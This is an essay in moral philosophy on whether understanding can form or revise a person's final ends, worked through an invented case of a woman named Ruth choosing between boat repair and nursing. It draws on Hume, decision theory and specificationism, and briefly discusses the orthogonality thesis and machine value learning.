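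Aristotle didn't think that ends were beyond knowledge, either. He held that people wish for what seems good to them, that their character affects what seems good, and that a good person sees this truly. He also described practical wisdom as a "true apprehension" of the end. Even the remark about means is less restrictive in another translation of the same book, *Voluntary Action and Choice, and an Examination of Courage and Temperance*, where people deliberate about "what conduces to the end". That phrase could cover working out what a good life consists in, as well as how to achieve one.

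Hume, in *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature*, separated reason from ends far more thoroughly. He described two kinds of reasoning. The first concerns relations between ideas, as in mathematics, and affects conduct only when it serves some practical purpose. A merchant adds up his accounts because he wants to know what sum will pay his debt. The second concerns causes and effects. When people expect pleasure or pain from something, they look for whatever would bring it about or prevent it. But if they care about neither the cause nor the effect, learning of the connection won't move them. Ruth may read that larch planks outlast pine ones, but she won't act on this if she doesn't care about boats or anything boats are good for.

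Hume concluded that reason can't oppose a passion either, because only an impulse can hold back another impulse and reason doesn't supply any. He called reason "the slave of the passions".

Hume also argued that a passion can't be false, because it doesn't represent things as being a certain way, as a belief does. He called it an "original existence," and thought being angry could no more be false than being thirsty or over five feet tall. He allowed that people may loosely call a passion unreasonable when it rests on a belief in something that doesn't exist, or when the person chooses means that won't work, but he placed the fault in the belief even then. For example, he might long for a fruit because he thinks it delicious, and his longing would stop once someone convinced him that it wasn't. Where there is no such mistake, he thought, reason can't condemn what a person wants, even if that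 person would rather see the whole world destroyed than have a finger scratched.

Hume argued that when reason seems to overrule our passions, a calm passion is overruling the others. Kindness to children and the love of life, for example, disturb the mind so little that people mistake them for reasoning. When Ruth decides that she ought to do something useful with her year, it feels like reaching a conclusion. Hume would say that her calm desire to be useful is stronger than her other desires.

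The claim that passions represent nothing is the weakest part of Hume's case. Anger is normally anger at somebody about something, and Ruth's wish to build boats is about boats. Hume may also have conceded more than he intended with the example of the fruit. Nobody can long for a particular fruit without having some idea of it, and people who hear a false account of it will long for something that isn't there. On Hume's own account, then, what people learn strongly affects which things they want, though it doesn't explain why they like good flavours in the first place. Hume has refuted claim (2) if final ends are all as general as liking good flavours, but not yet if they include wanting to keep a particular way of building boats alive.

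### Whether reasoning can produce a desire

Michael Smith's *The Humean Theory of Motivation* (1987) defends Hume's position without relying on the idea that passions represent nothing. It uses the difference between the shopper's list and the detective's in Anscombe's example, which philosophers call a difference in direction of fit, and explains it by how beliefs and desires behave. When a person perceives that something isn't so, a belief that it is so tends to disappear, while a desire that it be so tends to last and disposes the person to bring it about. Suppose Ruth believes that the yard has a place for her, and also wants one. When she sees that every bench is taken, she stops believing there is a place but still wants one, and she asks the owner again in April.

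According to this argument, Ruth can have a reason that actually motivates her only if she has a goal. Having a goal means being in a state that the world has to fit, and only desires are states of that kind. So a belief can't motivate her by itself, however well she understands what she believes.

Lecture notes on Smith from MIT OpenCourseWare point out that the world has to fit hopes and wishes as well as desires. Smith covers them all with Davidson's term "pro-attitude." But if anything that gets people to act counts as a desire, it is trivial that every action has a desire behind it. Smith needs a notion of desire narrow enough that somebody could deny the claim.

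Even if he has one, his conclusion is compatible with claim (2). We can't tell where a desire came from just by knowing that Ruth has one whenever she acts. Understanding the trade in February might have given her the desire she acts on in March.

Sinhababu (2009), in *The Humean Theory of Motivation Reformulated and Defended*, rules out at least one way that could happen. He adds a principle, which he calls "Desire Out? Desire In!", that reasoning can change a person's desires only if one of its premises is a desire. He points out that Smith has no such principle, and argues that without it "reason seems to be passion's master rather than its slave." He presents the principle as true of human beings and accepts that other agents might be different.

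Sinhababu defends the principle by describing desire in enough detail to explain apparent counterexamples. A desire motivates action, makes its object pleasant to think about, and directs attention. A hungry person who walks into a kitchen notices the coconut cream pie, not the grain of the table. Vivid images also make a desire much stronger. Sinhababu takes an example from Hume, in which Themistocles secretly planned to burn the other Greeks' ships while they were gathered in a nearby port. The Athenians let him explain the plan only to Aristides, who reported that it would be very advantageous and very unjust, and they voted unanimously against it. Hume thought the vote was no evidence of a great love of justice. The Athenians knew of the advantage only from the word "advantageous", and they might have voted differently if someone had described the burning ships.

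This suggests how Sinhababu could explain Ruth's month at the yard. She may always have had a faint desire to make things that last. Seeing a hull take shape every day made that desire vivid, and she mistook its new strength for a new end. On this account, understanding only put the right images in front of her.

That explanation fits people who rediscover an old enthusiasm, and Ruth has liked the idea of boats since childhood. But it supports the separation view less than it seems to. If an adviser studied the trade and told her "boats", she would have a general word and no images, like the Athenians, so her desire would probably be weaker than if she had gone herself. However, a good film might work as well as a visit, and watching a film takes much less than understanding a trade.

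Sinhababu's principle also doesn't limit how general the desire among the premises can be. Suppose Ruth starts from a desire not to waste the year, and a month's reasoning about what would count as waste leads her to want to keep the yard going. This satisfies the principle because her reasoning started from a desire, but most of what is distinctive about the new desire came from what she learned. The principle does rule out understanding forming ends without any prior desire, but claim (2), which is qualified by "largely", doesn't require that.

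### The regress argument

Sinhababu's principle is about human psychology. Another argument, that a final end cannot be learned, would apply to anything that learns. Petersen (2020), in *Machines learning values*, traces this argument to Aristotle and Hume and restates it to ask whether a machine could learn what to value.

Steve Petersen sets out an argument that final goals cannot be learned. If cosmic rays or a hammer blow rearranged someone's brain and she thought better afterwards, she wouldn't have learned anything, because learning means adjusting something in response to feedback. Feedback measures the gap between how things are and how they should be, so a learner needs a standard for how things should be. Suppose she corrects her final end because it fell short of some standard. Then the old end was only a way of meeting that standard, which was her real final end all along. If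 she then corrects the standard, she must be using a further one. The conclusion is that final goals "can have no indicative content, and so no learnable content", where Petersen uses "indicative content" to mean whatever in a mental state reports how things are.

He illustrates this with AlphaZero, a program whose makers taught it only the rules of chess. After playing against itself for a few hours, it valued its queen more than its knights. But it valued the queen only because having one usually helps to win, and it would sacrifice it whenever that won the game. It learned a lot about what to value on the board without changing its goal of winning.

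Ruth's case shows the problem this argument poses for the dependence view. In March she says that her peaceful January idea of boats was a mistake, so she must be judging it by some standard. If her standard is that the work should absorb her, then she wanted absorbing work all along, boats and nursing were two ways of getting it, and she didn't get a new final end. If she had no standard, then her wants merely changed, as they might after a head injury. In that case she didn't learn her new end, and she has no grounds for calling the January idea a mistake.

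The point about journeys also suggests a reply to the regress. Each time Ruth corrects an end, she needs some standard that she isn't questioning, but the standard can change. This winter she might judge boatbuilding by whether it leaves her time for her brother. Next winter, when she knows what the work means to her, she might reconsider how much time to give him. Neither end has to be the final one behind all the others. A defender of the regress can ask what decides which of the two ends she revises on a particular occasion, and whatever decides it looks like another standard. Petersen himself escapes the regress by letting people make a vague final end more definite.

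It also matters how specific the supposed real final end is. Petersen discusses Scrooge, the miser in Dickens's *A Christmas Carol*. One could say that Scrooge's final end was hoarding wealth until he learned a better one, spreading good cheer, or that he always wanted to be happy and changed his mind about how. Both descriptions fit the story. But if the second is right, Scrooge had the same final end when he drove away carol singers as when he bought the turkey, and knowing it would tell us almost nothing about how he would live. Aristotle remarked that calling happiness the chief good seems a platitude, and that people still want a clearer account of what it is.

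A defender of the regress argument can always protect the final end by making it more general, but then more of what Ruth aims at becomes something she can learn. If her only unlearned end is to be happy, and everything from carpentry to caring for the sick is a belief about how to be happy, then someone who hands over all such beliefs has handed over nearly everything in dispute. The argument would better support the separation view if people's unlearned ends were specific enough to decide between Ruth's options, as some may be. A strong dislike of hospitals, for example, would rule out nursing without any research.

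The philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is a similar claim about artificial intelligence. It holds that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal, so a machine far cleverer than any human might still want only to make paper clips. Bostrom and others add that a rational machine would never change its final goal, because it could only do so for the sake of a higher goal, and a final goal by definition has none above it. Totschnig (2020), in *Fully Autonomous AI*, replies that a machine's understanding of the world determines both what its goal means and whether it considers the goal valid. Once the machine has used up all the paper and all the people, for example, it is unclear whether a bent piece of wire still counts as a paper clip. Totschnig also argues that a machine with a general understanding of the world would know that goals need some value to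 support them, and would drop a goal that had none. The point about meaning is persuasive, and it applies equally to Ruth's wish for "boats". The point about validity is weaker, because a machine might understand that people expect goals to have such support and not care whether its own did. To show that it would care, Totschnig needs the link between understanding and wanting that Bostrom denies.

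### What free information is worth

Decision theorists can calculate the value of knowledge to someone whose wants stay fixed. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good published a proof that free information never lowers, and usually raises, the expected utility of a rational agent who will use it.

Suppose nursing is worth 5 to Ruth whatever happens. The yard is worth 10 if it survives the year and 0 if it closes, and the probability that it survives is 0.4. The yard's expected utility is 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 0 = 4, so given what she knows now, she should choose nursing, with an expected utility of 5.

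Now suppose that she can find out for certain, before choosing, whether the yard will survive. With probability 0.4 she learns that it will, goes there and gets 10. With probability 0.6 she learns that it won't, takes nursing and gets 5. Before she finds out, her expected utility is 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 5 = 7. The information is worth 2 to her, the difference between 7 and 5.

Good's proof covers imperfect information as well. Write p(e) for the probability of getting a piece of evidence e, and EU(a|e) for the expected utility of act a once the agent has it. Then

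Σ p(e) · max EU(a|e) ≥ max EU(a)

where the sum runs over all the evidence she might get and each maximum is over the acts open to her. The left side is what she can expect if she looks first, and the right side is what she can expect if she chooses now. The left can't be smaller, because whatever she finds out, she can still do what she would have done without looking. It is larger if some possible finding would make her do better by changing her mind.

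For example, an accountant might read the yard's books and predict whether it will survive or close, with an 80% chance of being right in either case. He will predict survival with probability 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.44. If he does, the chance that the yard will survive rises to about 73%, and Ruth should go there. If he predicts closure, it falls to about 14%, and she should choose nursing. With his opinion, her expected utility is 6, so the opinion is worth 1.

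Ruth doesn't have to understand the accounts. She needs only the verdict and an idea of how reliable he is. She could even give him her table of utilities and let him choose for her, and she would do just as well. Her utilities stay at 10, 5 and 0 throughout, whoever does the thinking. This is the most exact version of the separation view, and it is correct for a great many decisions.

But Good assumed that utilities stay the same, so his theorem can't be evidence that they do. If Ruth expects a month at the yard to change what she wants, she has to decide whether to judge the month by her January utilities or her March ones, and the proof doesn't cover that choice. By her January utilities, she might reasonably refuse some free experiences, just as many people decline to try gambling because they suspect they would enjoy it.

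### Options that are not in the table

The table also contains only what Ruth has already thought of. Perfect information about whether the yard will survive raises her expected utility to 7, but it doesn't include the value of a sail loft she has never heard of. In their 2013 paper *"Reverse Bayesianism"*, the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø model what happens when growing awareness adds to a table like hers.

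In their model, a state of the world specifies which consequence each act would have. Say Ruth is aware of two acts, the yard and nursing, and two consequences, a steady living and a wasted year. Each act could lead to either consequence, so there are 2 × 2 = 4 states. If she hears about the sail loft, she has a third act, and each old state splits in two according to how the sail loft would turn out, giving 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 states. If she instead discovers a third consequence, such as becoming one of the last people who can build a certain kind of hull, there are 3 × 3 = 9 states, five of which she couldn't have described before.

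Ordinary probability theory covers how to rule possibilities out but gives little guidance on adding new ones. Under Karni and Vierø's rule, the old possibilities keep their relative odds. If Ruth had given her four states probabilities of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, and now gives the five new ones 20% between them, the old four shrink to 32%, 24%, 16% and 8%, so the first is still four times as likely as the last. Karni and Vierø also assume that she ranks gambles among the old consequences as she did before, so her old utilities don't change.

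This partly answers whether a new option is a new end or only a new means. The sail loft is a new means. It leads to a steady living or a wasted year, and Ruth already has utilities for both, so once she knows the odds she can work out where it ranks. A friend could tell her about it, and an accountant could estimate the odds. The rare hull is a new consequence and needs its own utility, which Ruth can't get from her old utilities or from the rule for probabilities.

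A follower of Hume can answer that the new number still comes from an old want. Perhaps Ruth has always liked to be needed, and the rare hull is another way to be needed. This is the same problem as Scrooge's case, and watching Ruth won't settle it, because watching people doesn't reveal their goals without further assumptions. A fairer test is whether someone who knew everything Ruth wanted in January, and everything about hulls, could have worked out the number. If so, she found a new means to an old end. If her wants in January were too vague to fix the number, she gained a new end, even if an old liking helped her do so.

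In 2017 Karni and Vierø extended their approach to people who suspect that there are consequences they can't yet describe, much as Ruth half suspects that the right thing isn't on her list. Such a person can be hopeful or fearful about the unknown and act on that feeling, perhaps by holding back some of her savings, but she can't aim at any particular part of it.

The owner of the yard can tell Ruth how likely she is to master the rare hull, and she can take his word for it, but he can't look up how much mastering it should matter to her. Her brother, who knows her well, might correctly guess that she would love the work. Even then, he would be predicting what she will want once she understands what the work involves, and she doesn't want it yet.

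## How deliberation and action make ends definite and revise them

Ruth wants to do something useful with her year. She can't act on this yet because almost anything might count, so she has to decide what a useful year would be before she looks for means. Philosophers call this specification. It makes a vague end definite enough to act on by settling what would count as achieving it. Specification is probably the most common way understanding shapes an end, since people often start with vague ends.

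### From a vague end to a plan

Millgram (2008), in *Specificationism*, gives the example of Aramis, a transport system on which French public bodies and their contractor Matra spent about half a billion francs during the 1970s and 1980s. A passenger would sit down, enter a destination and read the newspaper until arrival, with no changes or stops on the way. Anyone who commutes through heavy traffic might say that somebody should build it. Millgram responds "build what?", because nobody could ask a supplier to bid on a part until designers had decided what the system was.

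The title of the philosopher Aurel Kolnai's 1962 paper, "Deliberation Is of Ends", reverses Aristotle's remark that people deliberate about means. *The Eclipse of Instrumental Rationality* lists Kolnai among the few who think that all genuinely practical reasoning is about ends. It is hard to find a clear exception, even though the view sounds extreme. Suppose Ruth is choosing between a cheap slow train and an expensive fast one. She can learn from a timetable that both are means of getting to the coast, but she has to decide how much she cares about the money and the time.

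Wiggins (1980), in *Deliberation and Practical Reason*, argues that Aristotle's account allows deliberation to make ends definite, because something can be "toward" an end in two ways. It can cause the end, as a cloak makes a cold person warm, or be part of it, as a swim before breakfast is part of what makes a holiday good. Someone planning a holiday usually knows how to book a room but is less sure whether a good holiday would mean a week of walking or a week of lying down. Until she knows, she has no definite end to find means to. Wiggins adds that if she has trouble with the means, she can go back and look for a more practicable version of the end.

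In *Aristotle's Denial of Deliberation about Ends*, Cammack thinks that this misreads Aristotle. She argues that he held that nature gives people their ends, and that he reserved the word "deliberation" for practical matters within a person's power. But she accepts that people can reflect on an end in other ways, including by specifying it, so her objection does not apply to the process itself.

In *Specifying ends*, Richardson (1994) treats specification as a relation between two ends, distinct from deducing an action from a rule and from finding a means. Roughly, a definite end specifies a vague one if achieving the first would be a way of achieving the second, and if the first adds relevant detail about what, where, when, how or for whom. Ruth can't deduce the detail, since "useful" doesn't entail "boats". She can't find it by studying causes either, because she is still deciding which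 effect she wants.

Her end might go through four versions:

1. To do something useful with the year.
2. To do work that particular people would miss if nobody did it.
3. To learn to repair the wooden boats that people on this coast still fish from.
4. To work at the yard four days a week from April, and to be able to replace a plank without help by October.

She gets from version 1 to version 2 by thinking about cases. In the planning office she wrote reports that her managers called useful. One report went missing for a month and nobody asked for it. She realises that she wouldn't count another year of such reports as useful, whatever her managers said. Version 2 rules out the walk to Santiago but leaves nursing, the farm and boats.

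Version 3 depends on facts. Nursing training would outlast Ruth's savings, and her brother has already hired someone for the summer. The owner of the yard tells her that eleven wooden boats still fish from this coast and that he is the only person left who repairs them. At first she wants to learn to build such boats, but he says nobody learns that in a year. This problem with the means makes her reconsider the end. She could keep "build" and give up the one-year limit, or keep the limit and settle for "repair". She chooses "repair" because she also wants some money left next winter. Version 4 is ordinary planning, most of which a friend could do for her.

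Richardson's doctoral dissertation, *Rational Deliberation of Ends*, points out that the best way to specify one end depends partly on a person's other ends, some of which conflict, and asks how anyone avoids specifying it arbitrarily. Ruth has part of an answer, since she can explain each change by a fact or by something else she wants. But with larger savings, she might have ended up choosing nursing and explained the changes that led there just as well.

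Other people supplied most of the facts here, and an adviser could have written version 4 on a card in January. The end on the card would be as definite as the one Ruth reached herself. But if the yard closed in July, Ruth could go back to version 2 and look for other work that people would miss, while someone who had only the card would have to go back to the adviser.

Schmidtz (2008), in *Choosing Ends*, denies that specifying an end amounts to deliberating about it. A person can consider whether to run two miles without considering whether to exercise, or whether to wear a maroon tie without considering whether to wear a suit. Likewise, Ruth has never asked whether to be useful, and this is a limit on specification. But while everyone already knows that running counts as exercise, Ruth had to decide whether unread reports count as useful, and her decision changed what she was aiming at.

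In *Ultimate ends*, a later chapter of the same book, Richardson (1994) tries to extend specification to the end for whose sake a person does everything else. He uses two long invented examples to answer the objection that ordinary people never deliberate at that level. The examples can show that such deliberation makes sense, but not how often people do it.

### How deliberation adds and removes desires

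Specification keeps a vague end and makes it more definite. Bernard Williams argues in *Internal and external reasons* that deliberation can also give a person new desires and remove existing ones, though he agrees with Hume that reasons depend on what a person already cares about.

Williams imagines a man who wants a gin and tonic and has a bottle of petrol that he believes is gin. If the man mixes the petrol with tonic and drinks it, his desire and his belief will explain why. Williams thinks it would still be odd to say that the man has a reason to drink it, and natural to say that he only thinks he has one. On Williams's account, a desire gives someone no reason to act if she has it only because of a false belief, or if she is wrong that the action would satisfy it. Both conditions apply to the man. He wants to drink what is in the bottle only because he believes it is gin, and drinking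 it won't satisfy his desire for gin.

So far this fits the separation view well. A friend who can smell petrol could correct the man's mistake, and he would still want gin. But Williams also says that deliberation can do more than find means to satisfy a person's "subjective motivational set", his term for everything that moves her, including her loyalties, projects, emotional habits and ways of evaluating things. She can schedule two things she wants so that she gets both. She can ask which of two conflicting wants matters more to her, without assuming, as Socrates did in the *Protagoras*, that both are amounts of one thing. Or she can work out what would make an evening entertaining, which is another case of specification.

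He also gives imagination a large role. Someone may favour a plan because she hasn't imagined concretely enough what it would be like. When she does, whether alone or because other people press her, she may stop wanting it. Imagining something else may also give her a new desire.

Ruth likes the idea of walking to Santiago until she makes herself picture the nineteenth day, with wet socks, a dormitory full of snoring strangers, and nobody who cares whether she arrives. Then she no longer wants to go. She already knew that it rains in Galicia and that people snore, so unlike the man with the petrol, she was not wrong about a fact. A follower of Hume could say that the vivid picture only strengthened an old dislike of discomfort. But then discomfort would have to be what mainly put her off, and she may find that it was the thought that nobody would care whether she arrived.

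Williams admits that he has no sharp line between deliberating and merely being struck by something. He sees a continuum "from rational thought to inspiration and conversion" and thinks a good theory should preserve the vagueness. The vagueness is true to life, but it makes claim (2) harder to test, because a defender could count almost any change of heart as a result of understanding.

Williams thinks understanding can take a person a long way from the wants she starts with, but she has to start with some. In a story by Henry James, Owen Wingrave hates everything about military life, but his family insist that he must join the army because all his male ancestors were soldiers. Williams thinks the family are wrong, or at best unclear, in saying Owen has a reason to enlist if he couldn't come to want to enlist by deliberating from anything he cares about.

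### Choosing an end in order to have one

In January, Ruth wants to find something to do, a want she could easily overlook. David Schmidtz argues that such wants make it possible to choose final ends rationally.

Schmidtz starts from three familiar kinds of ends, which are final, instrumental and constitutive. If someone goes for a two-mile run because she wants some exercise, the run is a constitutive end, because running is exercise rather than a means to it. He adds a fourth kind, the maieutic end, named after Socrates's comparison of teaching with midwifery. A person achieves a maieutic end by coming to have other ends. For example, a teenager called Kate wants a career but has no idea what to do with her life. By settling on surgery, she achieves the end of choosing a career.

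Schmidtz argues that surgery can still be a final end for Kate, and not just a means, because her reasons for choosing an end can differ from her reasons for pursuing it. If she operated only for prestige, she would have no reason to go on once she stopped caring about it. But her teenage wish to settle on a career disappears once she has settled on one, and she carries on operating. Schmidtz himself may have nurtured his love of writing partly because it would help him get a university job, but he doesn't expect to stop wanting to write when he retires.

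This also bears on the regress argument, which holds that a person who corrects an end must be relying on a further end that was her real end all along. If Schmidtz is right, the end a person relied on in choosing can vanish once she has chosen. He compares it to a launching pad, which a rocket leaves behind, rather than to the foundation of a house.

Almost any career would satisfy Kate's wish to have one, so she needs a way to compare them. Schmidtz suggests asking how much each would give her to live for, and offers several rough guides. The work should draw on her talents. Kate loves playing jazz guitar, but her friends call her playing intolerable, so it will never make her feel competent. The work should also be hard enough to hold her interest, but not overwhelming. People who build model ships would get bored if a ship took only a moment to assemble. Ending world hunger matters more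 than coaching children's football, but coaching may give a person more to live for if trying to end hunger only frustrates her.

Using these guides requires a good deal of understanding, both of the work and of oneself, though other people can supply some of it, as Kate's friends do. A person's own sense of what matters can also mislead her. Schmidtz describes a chess grandmaster who finds chess supremely important partly because he is losing the capacity to care about anything else. An outsider might see this sooner than he does.

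When the guides don't settle the choice, Schmidtz thinks it can be rational to choose something anyway and hope to grow into it. He also claims that people grow into their own choices more readily than into choices others make for them, because habit and the wish to justify oneself have less effect when someone else chooses. If so, the adviser's client is at a disadvantage even if the adviser was right about nursing. But Schmidtz cites no studies for this claim. His explanation also depends on who chose, not on who understood, so a client who freely took the adviser's advice might grow into nursing quite well.

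### Finding out by doing

Kate could compare careers before starting one, but much of what she needs to know is easier to learn once she has started. Millgram's dissertation, *Instrumental and Non-Instrumental Practical Reasoning* (1991), argues against the common view that people can reason about how to get what they want but not about what to want. He developed his alternative in *Practical Induction* (1997). According to Buckareff's review, *Elijah Millgram, Practical Induction*, Millgram's opponents hold that reasoning starts from "desires immune to revision."

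Induction normally means generalising from observed cases, as when someone who has seen many white swans expects the next to be white. Millgram argues that people learn what matters in the same way. Someone who finds one committee after another dreary may conclude that committees aren't worth joining. Pleasure and boredom work somewhat like observations here, and the conclusion guides what she does next. Ruth might notice in her second week that she looks forward to fitting planks and dreads talking to customers, although she had expected the reverse.

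Hume would call this reasoning about cause and effect, since Ruth always wanted pleasure and has found out that planks cause it. That may be true of some of what she learns. But if she would refuse a pill that gave her the same pleasure while she fitted a plank badly, then she now wants the plank to fit, and she found out about the plank only by working on it.

John Dewey made a related argument about means in *Theory of Valuation* (1939). He used "end-in-view" for a result that a person foresees and uses to organise what she is doing now. He thought people form ends-in-view when something is lacking or has gone wrong, and should judge these ends by how well they deal with the trouble. It follows that nobody can judge such an end properly without looking at what it takes to reach it.

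Dewey illustrated this with Charles Lamb's comic essay on the origin of roast pork. A house burns down with pigs inside. Someone touches one, burns his fingers, puts them in his mouth and discovers that roast pork is delicious. After that, people who want roast pork shut pigs in a house and set fire to it. Dewey observed that if an end had its value apart from the means, there would be nothing ridiculous in this, since people got the pork they wanted. Their conduct is absurd only when one compares the value of the pork with the value of the house they burned to get it.

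A decision theorist can reply that the villagers also wanted houses and just forgot to put them in the table. That is a fair description of the villagers, who can see their mistake without changing what they want. It fits less well when a person doesn't yet know what giving something up will mean to her. Ruth knew in January that boatbuilding would take up her Saturdays. By March she also knows that she misses her brother dropping in for lunch on those days. She may still want to work at the yard, but not every week.

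The story also suggests that delegation can keep people from revising their ends. A villager who sends a servant for roast pork, and lives too far away to see the smoke from the burning house, has no occasion to reconsider how much she likes pork. An honest bill would help if somebody had thought to include the cost of the house.

Chai and Railton, a computer scientist and a philosopher at the University of Michigan, explain more generally why acting teaches people things in their working paper *Agency in Humans and AI* (2025, updated July 2026). They describe agency as a set of capacities that come in degrees, such as representing one's surroundings, having goals, planning and learning. A sponge larva has few of these capacities and can't plan, yet it swims toward light, dodges immediate threats and finds a place on a reef to anchor itself. Anything that acts on an expectation can discover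 that the expectation was wrong, so every action is also an experiment, and Chai and Railton call agency "a form of inquiry."

Chai and Railton mainly describe how agents correct their expectations, not their ends. A larva that finds no room on the reef has learned something about the reef. They do say that humans and other natural agents also change their end goals, whereas people mostly set the goals of current AI systems from outside. They suggest that fixed responses serve an agent well in familiar conditions but make it less able to adapt to new ones. This explains why being able to change one's ends would be useful, but not how learning changes them.

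The missing step may be that people also have expectations about how much things will matter. Ruth expects the launch of her first repaired boat to be the best day of the year. On the day she is rather bored, and she realises that she was happiest on a wet Tuesday when a difficult plank finally went in. If she had paid someone else to do the repair and only come to the launch, she would have learned that launches bore her, but not that fitting a difficult plank makes her happy. Yet Chai and Railton also write that people learn most of their goals from others, along with their skills and knowledge. A month of watching and talking to the owner might have taught Ruth much of this.

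### Blended ends and the search for coherence

Defenders of the regress argument will ask what standard Ruth used to judge the wet Tuesday better than the launch. Petersen answers that if her final end is vague enough, it can stay the same and still leave her much to learn. He borrows an example from Nick Bostrom, in which a machine's goal is to realise whatever values someone has written down and sealed in an envelope. The machine never changes its goal, but it can keep improving its guesses about what the envelope contains.

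People don't carry envelopes, so Petersen has to explain where a vague final end could come from and how it could have definite content. He proposes that it is a blend of many simpler ends. His example is a frog that snaps at small dark moving things. If it will also snap at a metal pellet, there may be no answer to whether it is after flies or just dark spots. A more complex frog might also need its prey to be warm, to buzz and to smell right, and might move to another pond if it keeps getting pellets. Each addition rules out some descriptions of what the frog is after, until "flies" is the only sensible one left.

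Petersen thinks that wants can combine in a similar way. People find simple things rewarding, such as food, company or novelty, but none of these is happiness. Someone who has to satisfy her wants for all of them at once, when those wants often conflict, may start to look for the best balance between them, which gives her a more complex end to learn about. He calls this proposal "the barest outline."

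Finding the balance is the hard part. Petersen tells a story about Howard Raiffa, a pioneer of decision theory, who had to choose between staying at Columbia and moving to Harvard. The philosopher Ernest Nagel suggested that he apply his own theories, and Raiffa is supposed to have replied, "Come on, Ernest. This is serious." Petersen uses invented scores to show why the theory might not have been enough.

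| | Research | Comfort | Culture | Simple total | Total with weights 5, 3, 2 | Total with weights 3, 3, 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard | 7 | 8 | 4 | 19 | 67 | 61 |
| Columbia | 5 | 6 | 9 | 20 | 61 | 69 |

Columbia narrowly wins if the scores are simply added. It wins more clearly if culture counts for most, but Harvard wins if research does. The scores don't determine these weights. Petersen doesn't believe the weights are arbitrary, because people agonise over such choices as though one balance would be better for them and they don't know which. Such choices do feel that way, but the feeling is weak evidence, since people might agonise in the same way even if no balance were better.

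Raiffa said in an interview that he did do the sums. He and his wife scored and weighted ten objectives, then behaved for a week as if they had decided, without formally committing themselves, to see how they slept. This was the kind of experiment Chai and Railton have in mind, and it tested the weights as well as the scores.

Petersen uses coherence, meaning how well all of a person's beliefs and wants fit together, to explain how she could set the weights without relying on a further end. He compares it to planning the tables at a wedding. Suppose four guests sit at two tables for two. Ann and Bob get on very well, so seating them together scores 3, but that leaves Cal with Dee, whom he can't stand, which scores −4. The total is −1. Seating Ann with Cal and Bob with Dee scores 1 for each pair, for a total of 2. If the remaining arrangement scores less than 2, this plan is the best, even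 though it separates the two best friends. The best plan depends on all the guests, and no one's wishes come first. The sums quickly become unmanageable with more guests, as there are nearly 489 million ways to divide twenty guests among four tables of five.

A person can treat her beliefs and wants in the same way. If she wants some grapes and believes she can't reach them, she may look for a ladder or she may stop wanting them. Which makes more sense depends on her other beliefs and wants. Ruth made this kind of choice when she found that "build" and "within a year" didn't fit together, and gave up "build" to have some money left next winter. Next year, with a wage coming in, she might keep "build" and give up the time limit. She can revise any of her ends in light of the others, so she doesn't need one that ranks above the rest.

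A defender of the regress can say that coherence itself is then the fixed final end. Petersen accepts this and calls coherence the "ultimate umpire", though he notes that Richardson would disagree. This concedes little, because nobody can aim at coherence alone. A person must have other wants to fit together, and coherence doesn't determine whether she starts with boats or with patients.

A more serious worry is that coherence can be too easy to achieve. The fox in the fable can't reach the grapes, so he decides that they are sour, and then his beliefs and wants agree. Petersen calls this "thinkful wishing," the reverse of wishful thinking, because the thinker adjusts what she wants to match how things are. Ruth could make her ends fit her savings by no longer wanting anything that costs money, so their fitting together doesn't show that she has learned what is worth doing. One check is to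 imagine the obstacle gone. If the owner offered her a paid five-year apprenticeship and she still preferred repairing boats to building them, she probably didn't form that preference just because building them was out of reach.

### Whether specification uncovers an end or forms one

A follower of Hume can accept nearly everything so far and still deny that understanding formed Ruth's end. On this view, she always wanted to do work that people would miss but had never put it into words, and the missing report helped her notice it. Specification, imagination and a month at the yard are then ways of uncovering what she already wanted.

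The best evidence for this is that people recognise the right version when they find it. Ruth can reject one suggestion after another without being able to say what is wrong with them, and then say "yes, that's it" to the next. She seems to have been comparing each one with something.

But people also reject several options and then feel sure of one when there was nothing to find. Someone trying to remember a neighbour's name rejects several wrong ones and then feels sure of the right one, which she knew all along. Parents naming a baby also reject several names and then feel sure of one, but the baby had no name until they chose it. The feeling of recognition is similar in both cases, so we can't use it to tell whether Ruth's case is more like remembering or naming.

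Schmidtz thinks that making an end definite is often more like naming something than discovering it. People develop clearer standards for judging ends over their lives, and he denies that these standards were there all along for reflection to reveal. He points out that people have limited self-knowledge, and that early in life there isn't much to know yet.

One way to tell the difference is to ask whether different routes would lead to the same end. Suppose two copies of Ruth start January with exactly the same wants. One spends a month at the yard and the other a month on a hospital ward, and later they swap, so that each eventually knows about both. If they are uncovering an end that was already there, they should finish by wanting the same thing. If one becomes a boatbuilder and the other a nurse, and each still prefers her own work when she fully understands the other's, then what Ruth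 wanted in January didn't settle which work she would come to prefer.

Different results wouldn't prove that understanding caused the difference, because people also get attached to whatever they are used to. So the experiment needs a third Ruth, who spends the same month at the yard sweeping the floor and never learns how a hull is built. If she became just as keen to repair boats for a living, familiarity would be enough to explain the change. If only the copy who understood the work came to want it, the explanation would have to include her understanding.

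Nobody can copy Ruth, but researchers could randomly assign many people with similar wants to learn about one field or another, or only to spend time around it, and then see what they aim at. Some of their ends would probably be uncovered rather than formed. A person who faints at the sight of blood, for example, doesn't form her dislike of surgery by learning about it. Ruth's wish to keep eleven fishing boats working is a better candidate for an end she formed. In January she didn't know the boats existed, and several other kinds of work would have equally satisfied her wish to be useful.

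The answer affects what Ruth can hand over to an adviser. If she already has a definite end that she hasn't noticed, a perceptive adviser could find it and tell her, as the interpretive physician tries to do for a patient. If her wants in January leave the matter open, there is no definite end to find, but the adviser can help her form one, or choose one for her and hope she grows into it.

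## How learning a practice shows a person what is worth wanting

Specification starts from an end that a person already has, however vague. But people also come to want things they had no wish for, and often no idea of, until they learned about them. Ruth could at least say in January that she wanted to be useful, while a child who has never cared about chess doesn't have even a vague wish about it to start from.

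### The child who plays chess for sweets

In *After Virtue* (1981), the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre imagines teaching chess to a clever seven-year-old who doesn't particularly want to learn but badly wants sweets. He offers the boy sweets for playing once a week and more for winning, and plays so that winning is difficult but possible. The boy now tries to win, but as long as he plays only for sweets, he has every reason to cheat if he can get away with it.

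MacIntyre hopes that in time the boy will start to enjoy what is peculiar to chess, such as its kind of analysis and the imagination needed to plan. He will then have a new reason to play, and a reason not to cheat. If he cheats by moving a bishop while MacIntyre is out of the room, he may still get the sweets, but he loses the enjoyment he now plays for.

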